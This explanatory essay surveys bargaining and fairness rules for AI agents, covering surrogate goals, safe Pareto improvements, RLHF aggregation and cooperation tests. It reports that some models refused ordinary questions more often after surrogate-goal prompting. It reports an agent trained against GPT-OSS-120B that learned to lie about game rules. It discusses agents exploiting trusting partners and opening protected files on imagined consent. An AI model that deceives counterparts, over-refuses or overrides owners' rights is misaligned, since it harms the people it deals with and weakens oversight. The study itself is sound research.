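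In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) describe normative disagreement, which arises when separately trained agents follow inconsistent welfare functions. They illustrate it with a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but have different tastes. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column picks Bach | Column picks Stravinsky |
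|---|---|---|
| **Row picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Choosing Bach gives the larger total payoff (5 against 4), while choosing Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more (2 against 1). If the players follow a coin toss that both can see, their average payoffs are 3 and 1.5, and the product of these, 4.5, is the highest available. Each of the three outcomes can be defended on a reasonable principle, but if one player aims for the largest total and the other for equality, both get nothing.

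The agents can fail to coordinate even if neither is selfish. If the row player insists on equality and the column player on the largest total, each argues for the concert the other prefers, and they still go to different concerts. The problem disappears in a symmetric version with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), because every impartial welfare function then recommends the coin toss, but real negotiations are rarely that symmetric.

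Reciprocity can make the disagreement worse. Stastny and colleagues designed a grid game with "cooperation" coins, which the players must collect together, and "disagreement" coins, which only one player can take. Always collecting the cooperation coins produces the largest total but favours one player. An agent that cares about equality would sometimes let the other player take a disagreement coin, while an agent trained to maximise the total would treat this as defection. If the total-maximising agent plays a form of tit for tat, it will punish a partner who was only trying to make the payoffs more equal.

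Their remedy is to let an agent follow different rules in different circumstances. They modified approximate Markov tit-for-tat so that each agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions and cooperates on one that is in both agents' sets. This significantly increased cooperation in their experiments, but it didn't remove a basic trade-off between cooperating with more partners and avoiding exploitation. If A's agent in version one accepts both Nash's rule and the utilitarian rule, B's agent can claim to accept only the utilitarian rule and get 70 hours instead of 50.

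### Graded refusal

An agent can also accept a deal it considers unfair, provided the other side doesn't profit from demanding it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* explains this with four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, using the standard payoffs except that mutual defection gives each player 2 points instead of 1. Each player scores 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

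Suppose the agent considers (12, 12) fair, but its counterpart will cooperate in only three of the four rounds and expects the agent to cooperate in all of them. The result would be (9, 14), which gives the agent 1 point more than mutual defection would. Yudkowsky argues that the agent should still refuse, because otherwise any counterpart who can predict its behavior will offer it only this deal.

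Another counterpart honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair. If the agent agreed to that, it would give others a reason to adopt convenient beliefs about fairness. But it can safely accept (10, 11). The agent then gets 2 points more than from mutual defection, while the counterpart gets 11, less than the 12 it would have got by accepting the agent's idea of fairness. The counterpart also sees the agent getting less than its fair share, 10 instead of 11, so both can accept the compromise without rewarding what each sees as the other's bias.

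In practice, the agent prepares a list of deals, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). Each is less fair to the agent than the one before, but also worse for the counterpart. The counterpart prepares its own list, and they look for a deal both can accept. The agent may stop well before the disagreement point if the remaining deals are too lopsided.

The agent also has to consider the counterpart's other options. Offering half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price won't deter a buyer who can get the other half from another seller on the same terms.

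One objection is that (10, 11) wastes value. One reader proposed giving each player the score that the other player considers fair for them. The agent thinks the counterpart should get 12 and the counterpart thinks the agent should get 11, so the result is (11, 12), which is better for both. Neither can raise its own score by changing its idea of fairness, because that idea affects only the other player's score.

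Another reader replied that this is also the weakness. The counterpart gets 12 whether it says the agent deserves 12, 11 or 9, so it can lower the agent's score without lowering its own, out of spite or as a bargaining threat. Even a tiny penalty gives it a reason not to. The penalty can be very small between agents that can read each other's decision procedures, but it should be larger when communication is unreliable.

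The right size for the penalty also depends on who else the counterpart meets. Suppose a tenth of all agents are pushovers who accept (9, 14). A counterpart that insists on that deal gains 2 points from each pushover, so the other nine tenths have to hold its score at least 0.22 points below 12 for honesty to score higher overall. If half of all agents are pushovers, the penalty has to be at least 2 points.

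*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns the idea into a formal procedure. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. The players find the outcomes that belong to every set and choose one that is Pareto optimal among them. The paper proves that such an outcome exists if the sets meet a continuity condition.

In one of its examples, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2, and players can cooperate part of the time. Each thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always does, which would give it 1.1 points and the other 0.8. Each therefore lets the other have at most 0.8 points and, as a penalty, lowers that limit by 0.1 points for every point its own score falls short of 1.1. They end up with about 0.77 points each. Without the penalty, each would have got 0.8, and if both had thought equal effort was fair, each would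 have got 1. The disagreement therefore accounts for 0.2 points of each player's loss, and the penalty for about 0.03.

The procedure doesn't protect a player that doesn't guard against exploitation. If one player is willing to cooperate whatever the other does, every outcome in which it cooperates is on the shared list, and the procedure has no rule for choosing among them. Each player checks only that it isn't being exploited, and may exploit others. An agent meant to respect its counterpart's interests needs a separate rule to do so.

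### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

When there is no compromise to accept, an agent can get a similar effect by choosing at random. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of $10, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. In the textbook solution, the proposer offers $1 and the responder accepts, since $1 is better than nothing. A passage in *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* applies the same logic to elections, where a presidential candidate would need to offer a group of voters only slightly more than the rival does.

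Suppose the responder thinks $5 is fair but is offered $4, which would leave the proposer with $6. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer gets 6*p* dollars on average, which is less than the $5 from a fair offer if *p* is below 5/6. So the responder accepts slightly less than five times in six.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Accept with probability just below | Responder's average |
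|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 5/6 (83%) | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 5/7 (71%) | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 5/8 (63%) | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 5/9 (56%) | $0.56 |

These are the highest acceptance rates that don't reward low offers. The responder accepts slightly less often than this, by a margin that grows as offers get worse, so the proposer always does better by moving closer to $5. A simpler rule, accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, also makes $5 the proposer's best offer, but the responder would accept $4 only 40% of the time and average $1.60 from such offers.

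B's agent could use the same method against A's threat. It considers 40 hours fair, which would give A 60 points. A offers 32.5 hours and would keep 67.5 points, or 40 if the talks fail. If B's agent accepts this offer with probability *p*, A averages 40 + 27.5*p* points, which is below 60 if *p* is less than 8/11, or about 73%. To calculate this limit, B's agent has to know what A would get without a deal. It also has to accept that A may carry out the threat in more than a quarter of cases.

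This wastes value too. When the offer is $4, about one deal in six collapses, at an average cost to the pair of $1.67. *Probabilistic Negotiation* replies that a low offer could be an honest mistake, so the responder doesn't try to retaliate and refuses only often enough to make the offer unprofitable. Always refusing would waste the whole $10. But the loss is still heavy when the parties' ideas of fairness are far apart, and one reader of the 2024 essay worried that in complicated real deals the method could be almost as bad as never giving in.

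Repeated offers are harder to handle. If the responder judges each offer separately, the proposer can start at $1 and raise the offer by a dollar after each refusal, often getting a deal in its favour on the way. If the responder accepts only a fair split after the first round, the proposer can still open with $1. If the responder accepts that offer half the time, the proposer gets $9 of the $10 in half the cases and $5 in the rest, an average of $7. The responder can avoid this by announcing the rule in advance and randomising only over the final offer. However, a proposer may return with a better offer because it has learned something new, and readers of the essay found no rule that allows for this without also rewarding the tactic of starting low.

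A more basic difficulty is that threateners can commit themselves too. An agent might resolve never to give in, hoping to discourage threats, while its counterpart resolves to carry out its threats whatever happens, hoping to discourage resistance. Both have the same reason to commit, and if both do, the agent refuses and the counterpart carries out its threat.

### Reducing the damage when talks fail

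In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for dealing with such failures. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60% of something before seeing that the other has done the same. The aim is to make their failure to agree less harmful, rather than to make them agree on a fair split.

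A safe Pareto improvement is a change *f* to the way parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with:

*u*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*p*) for every party *i* and every set of original strategies *p*

Here *u*ᵢ is party *i*'s utility, and *p* ranges over the strategies the parties might have used. In one example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a half share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that if the talks fail, they will fight for control without the device. Both would be better off without either changing its mind about what is fair.

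A surrogate goal does something similar for threats. Suppose Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has instructed his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her running the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, and his agent will be just as likely to give in. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses the same $100, but Bob's business is unharmed.

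This doesn't get Bob a better deal, since his agent gives in as often as before. It also works only if Alice believes that the agent cares about the burned money. If the agent cares equally about both threats, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one, so DiGiovanni suggests making the agent slightly more responsive to that one. Alice could then get the same concession with a slightly smaller threat.

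Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in a directory, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often a model gave in, and compared four methods:

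- a single prompt that explained the surrogate goal
- three separate prompts, which asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and respond to the translation
- the same three steps, with a model fine-tuned to do the translation
- fine-tuning a model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones

One advantage of separate prompts is that the model making the final decision never sees the surrogate threat, so it can't reason that burning the company's money would do the owner no harm.

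The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. A model should act in these scenarios as it did before it had the surrogate goal. The last column shows roughly how much its choices changed.

| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Change when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5 percentage points, or more than 10 if the model couldn't reason before answering |
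| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points |
| Fine-tuned responses | Best | About 9 points |

The single prompt had other side effects. It changed how models responded to ordinary threats, and it badly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some standard tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's test scores stayed about the same, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements. The three-step method had little or no effect on these measures. But its results for GPT-3.5 are unreliable because that model refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

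The experiment shows that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike, but the researchers had to shape the behavior they were measuring by rewriting the prompts. Before the rewrites, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The models could only give in or refuse, and no opponent chose which threat to make, so the experiment couldn't show whether Alice would switch to burning money. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may follow a single prompt better.

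### When parties would agree to this

Even if a change would leave everyone better off, each party might decline to join. DiGiovanni gives three reasons. A counterpart who joins may demand more, because failing to agree would now do less harm, while one who stays out may bargain harder against those who have joined. The parties may also insist on different improvements, which would leave them with a new bargaining problem.

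DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that agents can avoid all three problems if they choose their strategies at the same time, can check how each other's strategies would have responded to different ones, and don't expect those who stay out to punish those who join. The agenda proposes to find out which of these conditions are necessary, since real agents may move at different times and struggle to verify what others would have done.

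The agenda also considers what each party should have to promise about its demands. One candidate is a promise to demand the same whether or not the counterpart takes part. A stricter one is a promise to demand what the party would have demanded if it had known from the start that the counterpart wouldn't take part. A party that demands 60% of the pie from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the counterpart wouldn't take part, keeps the first promise but breaks the second. DiGiovanni doesn't yet know whether the stricter promise is necessary.

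If it is, it matters whether developers set the agent's surrogate goal or its demands first. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about the threats its demands might provoke, so it has a reason to keep those demands moderate. If its developers set the demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later absorb the threats, they can ask for more at no risk to themselves.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but warns that developers could rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against other dangers. If a conflict then prevented the AI from reaching any human, it could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case, though a developer would have to word it carefully to keep an AI from using it as an excuse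 to change its values.

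## Training language-model agents to act on these rules

The agents that played Cleanup and Harvest learned all their behavior from reward. By the time anyone gives a language model an objective, it has already learned from many accounts of bargains, promises and revenge, and its developers have usually trained it to be helpful as well. Its objective also comes from several sources: the rewards it received in training, the examples it learned to imitate and the instructions it gets when it is used. These can conflict, for example if a company instructs a model to treat suppliers fairly after training that rewarded only closed deals.

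*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these starting habits with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time when it moved first, while people in an earlier experiment did so 30% of the time. Changing the payoffs made little difference to GPT-4o's choices. Two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated. A developer therefore can't assume that any given language model starts out generous or selfish.

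Instructions alone didn't make GPT-4o respond much to payoffs. It cooperated often both when told to be purely self-interested and when told to balance self-interest with morality. A single prompt was also the weakest method in the surrogate-goal experiments. Developers who want dependable behavior usually have to change the model itself.

### Reinforcement learning in games

One way to train language models to act on these rules is to have them play social dilemmas against each other and reward them for the points they score. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tried this with several open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. All ended up playing greedily, including those that began by cooperating. Ordinary training treats the other player as part of the environment, so taking more always looks like an improvement.

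Their new game, Trust-and-Split, shows the downside of this. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends the other one message and then claims a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the game scales them down in proportion. Both hands and claims then become public, so a player can find out whether the other lied.

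If the player with the winning hand always gets all the coins, the players average 50 points each. If both always claim all the coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. The models with ordinary training ended up at 27.5. They told each other their hands honestly but still claimed all the coins.

Piche and colleagues replaced the ordinary update with a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better things turned out than they usually do from the same position, and ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment instead scores the agent's action at step *t* by

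A*ₜ* + βγ × (γA*ₜ*₋₁ + γ²A*ₜ*₋₂ + …) × B*ₜ*

Here A is the agent's advantage, B is the counterpart's, γ makes older steps count for less, and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose β and γ are both 1, and the agent can give up 1 point so that its counterpart gains 3. If recent rounds have gone 2 points better than usual for the agent, helping scores −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, so training encourages it. If they have gone 2 points worse, helping scores −1 − 2 × 3 = −7, and training discourages it.

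This is much like the Reciprocator's ledger, except that the sum in brackets records how well the agent has done, regardless of who was responsible. The agent also has a different reason to help. The method's derivation assumes that the counterpart tends to choose whatever it expects to bring the most reward, so the agent helps in order to make cooperation rewarding for the counterpart. The formula does not value the counterpart's welfare for its own sake.

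The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for versions of a Qwen 2.5 model with about 7 billion parameters. The "cooperators" were trained on the two players' combined points, and the "reciprocators" were trained with Advantage Alignment.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
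| Reciprocator and reciprocator | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocator and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocator and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The reciprocators gave up some of the gains from full cooperation and in return lost little to greedy players. But they also took advantage of players who never retaliated. In a similar game without messages, the gap was wider, at 134 points to 103. A company's negotiating agent trained this way would be a good partner for tough counterparts but a worse one for trusting counterparts.

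The researchers then trained new agents to beat a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning, the new agent learned to cheat. It would claim that scissors beat rock, and the larger model would accept this and ask for fewer coins. Against a reciprocator, the new agents found no such trick and learned to cooperate.

Reciprocators averaged 2.96 points per round with each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models wouldn't recognise the game. Without the added term, they averaged exactly 1, the score for mutual defection. The method isn't yet reliable. Two of eight training runs settled into greedy play, and all three runs with the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, ended in malformed text. All the games had two players, and training needs access to both players' rewards, as it did for the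 Reciprocator.

### Rewarding a moral principle

A developer who wants the agent to value good conduct for its own sake can reward that conduct directly. A utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. This gives the other player's points a fixed weight of 1, so the agent always cooperates and anyone can exploit it. A deontological reward judges the act instead of its results. For example, the developer could subtract points when the agent defects against someone who cooperated in the previous round. With the standard payoffs, a penalty of more than 2 points removes the incentive to do this, and the agent can still defect against a defector without penalty.

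The difference may help explain why, in earlier studies described in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), moral training encouraged cooperation but could leave models easier to exploit.

Such training has carried over to new situations only in some cases. *MoralReason* (2025) trained models on written moral dilemmas and tested them on unfamiliar ones. Training for deontological ethics raised the score for deontological choices from about 0.21 to 0.66, but training for virtue ethics had little effect. *Pedagogical Games* trained a model on numerical games without any moral language. Harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments then fell by up to 35%, but only after training on repeated public goods games, in which players contribute to a common pot. Training on two-player reciprocity games didn't carry over, although the field most often trains on a game of this kind, the Prisoner's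 Dilemma.

### Imitating an ideal player

Reinforcement learning leaves the model to discover a strategy. Lu and colleagues instead calculated what an ideal player would do and trained GPT-4o to imitate it. One of their ideal players cares only about its own points. The other, called *homo moralis*, also asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does, an idea borrowed from Kant. It maximises

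(1 − κ) × its own expected points + κ × its own points if the other player used the same strategy

with κ set at ½. The training examples assumed that 33% of other players cooperate when moving first, 28% after seeing cooperation and 11% after seeing defection. With those beliefs, the standard payoffs and an equal chance of moving first or second, three possible plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Own expected points | Points if both players follow it | Kantian score |
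|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate when first, copy when second | 1.25 | 3 | 2.13 |
| Cooperate when first, defect when second | 1.58 | 2.5 | 2.04 |
| Always defect | 1.88 | 1 | 1.44 |

The self-interested player always defects, while the Kantian player reciprocates even though its formula has no term for reciprocity. Planning to punish defectors doesn't lower the player's payoff in an imagined world where everyone follows the same plan and nobody defects first.

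The researchers wrote only 400 examples for each player, with different payoffs and a worked calculation in each. For most examples, they chose payoffs that would have led an altruist or someone who disliked inequality to act differently from the player, so that the model couldn't learn one of those motives by mistake. The table shows how often each player cooperated after training.

| Situation | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested model | Kantian model |
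|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| After cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| After defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |

On average, the Kantian model behaved much like the GPT-4o it was trained from, but the two differed when the payoffs changed. In one version, mutual cooperation gave each player 45 points, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 90 and the cooperator got 10. If every second mover exploited the first, players would average 50 points, more than the 45 from cooperating, so a Kantian shouldn't cooperate when moving second. The Kantian model cooperated in that position 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the original GPT-4o.

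The self-interested model always cooperated when moving first, even though its stated beliefs implied that it would earn more by defecting. The researchers suspect that their examples contained too many games in which cooperating first was the best move. With so little data, the model may have learned to cooperate first without learning to calculate whether that was the best move.

The tests outside these games give more reason for doubt. In one, pairs of models set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The usual competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. The self-interested models averaged 1.73 and the Kantian ones 1.64 when the instructions stressed long-run profit, and 1.48 and 1.44 when they stressed competition. Lu and colleagues see the lower prices as consistent with Kantian preferences, but a seller who asks "what if we both charged this?" has a reason to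 charge more, because both sellers earn most at the monopoly price. Under the researchers' formulas, two Kantian sellers in a single round would each charge about 1.71. Lower prices are good for customers, but the formula includes only the sellers' payoffs, so the training must have taught the models something else.

### Raters who disagree

Most language models learn much of what counts as good behavior from people's ratings of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. When raters disagree, a single reward model blends their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this pooling applies an unstated rule for weighing people against each other.

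Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, showed that a single reward model can fail to learn a minority's preferences. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

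Suppose 80% of raters want long answers, 20% want short ones, and each person's utility is the share of answers in the style they want. The rule for combining them makes a large difference:

| What the developer maximises | Share of long answers |
|---|---|
| Average utility | 100% |
| Product of everyone's utilities | 80% |
| Product of the two groups' utilities | 50% |
| Utility of the worse-off group | 50% |

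The last two rules ignore group size, so if only 1% of raters wanted short answers, half the answers would still be short. Under the product over individuals, 1% of the answers would be short.

Chakraborty and colleagues used the maximin rule in the last row. Their program assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each step of the language model's training then improves its score with whichever group is currently worst off. On one data set, 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's, GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model. With a single reward model trained on data with a ten-to-one majority, the figures were 55% and 45%. The majority did no worse under the maximin rule, but the test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4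 had also simulated the raters.

More recent work uses other welfare functions. *TriAlign* (2026) multiplies the rewards of different social groups, after adding a small constant to each so that a single zero doesn't make the whole product zero. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) addresses the earlier step of choosing whose ratings to collect when human feedback is scarce. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), methods based on welfare or bargaining reduce the dominance of one group, but the results depend heavily on the function chosen. Despite its name, "Nash learning from human feedback" differs from these methods because it looks for a Nash equilibrium in a contest between two policies for the population's preference, as *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) explains. If the population is split 80–20 between two styles, the majority's style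 wins that contest every time.

Averaging also has a serious defence, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) bases on a proof by Harsanyi. He showed that society must add up individuals' utilities if three conditions hold: individuals and society both obey the standard axioms of choice under risk, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. But comparisons between answers don't reveal those utilities. Suppose eight of ten raters each gain 1 point from answer A over answer B, and the other two each lose 10. Under the usual statistical model of choice, each of the eight picks A about 73% of the time and the other two almost never do. Answer A therefore wins 58% of comparisons, although choosing it would lower the group's total by 12 points.

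*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies how much such errors can reduce welfare in the worst case, and whether a limit on the loss can hold for many groups at once. Training a separate policy for each group works only if the groups don't overlap, because a person who belongs to at least two groups, such as a deaf teenager, still gets one answer.

### Working out what people would agree to

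Raters judge the answers they are shown. A caseworker who receives an agent's fiftieth email isn't one of the raters, so no formula for combining their ratings will protect her unless someone thinks to ask how the agent affects her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its role instead of aggregated preferences, and that everyone with a stake in that role should help negotiate those standards.

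Nobody can hold a negotiation before every email. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an agent approximate the agreement people would reach with unlimited time and information, and put in only as much effort as the case deserves. It could bring the parties together, simulate their negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone did the same, or simply follow an existing rule. In their formal version, the agent picks the method with the highest expected value of

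product of everyone's gains − cost of using the method

Suppose following a rule takes 1 unit of effort and simulating a negotiation takes 4. In a routine case, both lead to a deal in which two parties gain 3 points each, for a joint score of 3 × 3 = 9. After subtracting effort, the rule scores 9 − 1 = 8 and the simulation 9 − 4 = 5, so the agent should follow the rule. In an unusual case, the rule forbids the deal and scores −1, while the simulation has an 80% chance of finding it and scores 0.8 × 9 − 4 = 3.2 on average, so the agent should simulate.

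Subtracting a cost makes the agent's decision depend on the units used to measure each party's gain, a problem Nash's rule was supposed to avoid. If the agent measures one party's gain in units half the size, the product of the gains doubles from 9 to 18 but the cost stays at 4. The agent would then simulate more negotiations only because the units changed.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea with prompts on four models. They wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when its owner, a research collaborator, can't be reached. In the easy half, following the rule and simulating a negotiation gave the same answer. In the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protected. The researchers used four prompts. In the first three, they told the models to apply rules, to simulate a negotiation,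 or to choose between the two according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. In the fourth, a minimal prompt, they asked only for an answer.

All the models did almost perfectly on the easy cases. On the hard ones, rule-following produced little text but was often wrong, while simulated bargaining was nearly always right but produced the most text. Letting the model choose its method fell in between on accuracy and length, and helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

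However, the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, defining them as what an ideal negotiation would produce, and designed the hard cases so that the rule would fail. Both choices made simulated bargaining very likely to outperform the rule. The experiment is decent evidence that models can reason this way when asked, but nobody checked whether the owners of such files would have agreed.

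### Agreements nobody made

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Even if I would have sold you my painting for £100 on Monday, you can't take it on Tuesday and leave £100 on the table. A contractualist can reply that the imagined agreement is evidence of what is fair and isn't meant to create an obligation. This reply works well for choosing a general rule or dividing idle machine hours, but it is much weaker for opening a protected file, because only the owner can waive the right to decide who opens it.

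Doctors rely on imagined consent when a patient is unconscious, but only because they can't ask and waiting would be dangerous. The patient can also hold them to account afterwards. An agent could similarly act on imagined consent only when it can't reach the person and delay would do serious harm, and then promptly tell them what it did. Most of the time, an agent can send a message and wait for an answer.

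The model may also simulate the agreement inaccurately. In a study by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o estimated that about 67% of other players would return a first mover's cooperation, but 31% of people did. A negotiation simulated by a model that overestimates cooperation this much would produce consent too easily. An agent that works for one side also has a reason to conclude that the other side would agree. The rail-refund agent that passed on a mother's message could easily have reasoned that she wouldn't mind, because she wanted her daughter to get the money back.

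Even a low error rate matters when the possible harm is large. If opening a file does 1 point of good when the owner would have consented and 20 points of harm otherwise, the agent should be more than 95% sure of consent before opening it. A model that predicts consent correctly nine times out of ten would do better to leave every such file alone, unless it can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong.

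Other people can also rely on rules, an advantage the cost formula leaves out. A supplier can read a rule against opening protected files and check whether the agent kept it, but can't inspect a negotiation inside a model. To combine rules with negotiation, Levine and colleagues suggest having several models each argue for a different stakeholder, then having a human committee accept or reject the result before it becomes training data. The developer would still have to decide who sits on the committee.

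## Testing whether an agent treats others as intended

Levine and colleagues graded their models against answers they wrote themselves. Negotiating agents are easier to grade, because every deal leaves each party with a gain or a loss. A tester can calculate that gain or loss from what each party wanted and what it would have had without a deal. In a simulated negotiation, the tester sets both.

### What to measure

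Two basic measures use each party's gain over the disagreement point, *g*:

share of the surplus = one party's *g* / the sum of everyone's *g*

efficiency = the sum of everyone's *g* / the largest possible sum in which nobody's *g* is below zero

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller could gain £100 between them, and lose part of that through delays or badly chosen terms.

| | Deal one | Deal two |
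|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain | £93 | £48 |
| Seller's gain | £5 | £42 |
| Efficiency | 98% | 90% |
| Seller's share of the surplus | 5% | 47% |
| Product of the gains | 465 | 2,016 |

A developer who looked only at the total would choose the agent that made deal one, but Nash's rule strongly favours deal two.

To calculate each party's share of the surplus, a tester must measure gains in a common unit such as money. Without one, the tester can report each party's gain as a fraction of the most it could have gained, as in the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

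Measuring efficiency also requires a common unit, and the measure can count a fair division as wasteful. In version two of the machine-time example, Nash's deal gives A a gain of 20 points and B a gain of 40. The largest total gain that leaves nobody worse off is 80, so the deal is 75% efficient, even though it lies on the Pareto frontier. To measure distance from the frontier, a tester can calculate how far both gains could have grown in the same proportion. If A used the machine for 50 hours, B used it for 30 and it stood idle for 20, the gains would be 10 and 20. Nash's deal doubles both gains, so the parties would have got half of what they could have had.

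A tester should count how often a party ends below its baseline, and by how much, because averages can hide losses. A supplier who gains £10 in each of nine deals and loses £60 in the tenth still gains £3 on average. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, counted such losing deals in 9,840 simulated negotiations between a seller and a buyer who knew more about demand. The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the most capable group never did. These losses can't be seen in the overall figure for all the models, which is that the parties captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before counting the cost of delay.

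Another measure is how much an agent loses to an exploiter:

loss to an exploiter = what the agent would get by defending itself − what it gets from the exploiter

In Piche and colleagues' Trust-and-Split game, models trained to cooperate scored 10 points a round less against a greedy player than they would have by playing greedily themselves, while the reciprocators scored only 1.3 less. The tester should also reverse the roles and measure what the agent takes from a partner who never retaliates. The reciprocators did worse on that test because they took advantage of such partners.

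### Regret from the partner's side

Regret usually means how much better an agent could have done for itself. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, define an "altruistic regret" that measures the partner's loss instead. Over a series of rounds, it is

Σ (partner's payoff in a benchmark outcome − partner's actual payoff)

The benchmark is a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only their own. If there are several, any equilibrium is excluded if another would be better for both players, and the benchmark is the remaining one that is worst for the partner.

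In the concert game, suppose the agent is the row player. If both players go to Bach, the agent gets 4 points and the partner gets 1. If both go to Stravinsky, each gets 2. Both outcomes are equilibria, and Bach is worse for the partner, so the benchmark is 1 point per evening. If they meet at Bach on seven of ten evenings and miss each other on the other three, the partner gets 7 points instead of 10, and the agent's altruistic regret is 3. If they meet at Bach every evening, the regret is zero, even though the agent gets four times as much as the partner. Altruistic regret therefore detects failures to coordinate but can miss an unfair division.

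Altruistic regret sets an even lower standard in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. An agent that always defects has no altruistic regret if its partner always defects too. A developer could set a higher standard by measuring regret against the partner's payoff under the agent's intended bargaining rule. If that rule selected mutual cooperation, worth 3 points to each player, the agent's regret would be 2 points per round, because its partner gets only 1 point when both defect.

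Çelikok and colleagues designed the altruistic regret measure for long working relationships, in which a user who has corrected an assistant too often may stop telling it things. They prove that an agent can keep its altruistic regret low by imitating people until it has learned the partner's preferences, then committing to a strategy that lets the partner do well. The proof assumes that partners adapt sensibly to whatever the agent does.

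### Cooperation under different rules

The broadest recent test of cooperation comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They used four social dilemmas:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma
- a three-player public goods game
- a trust game, in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the return
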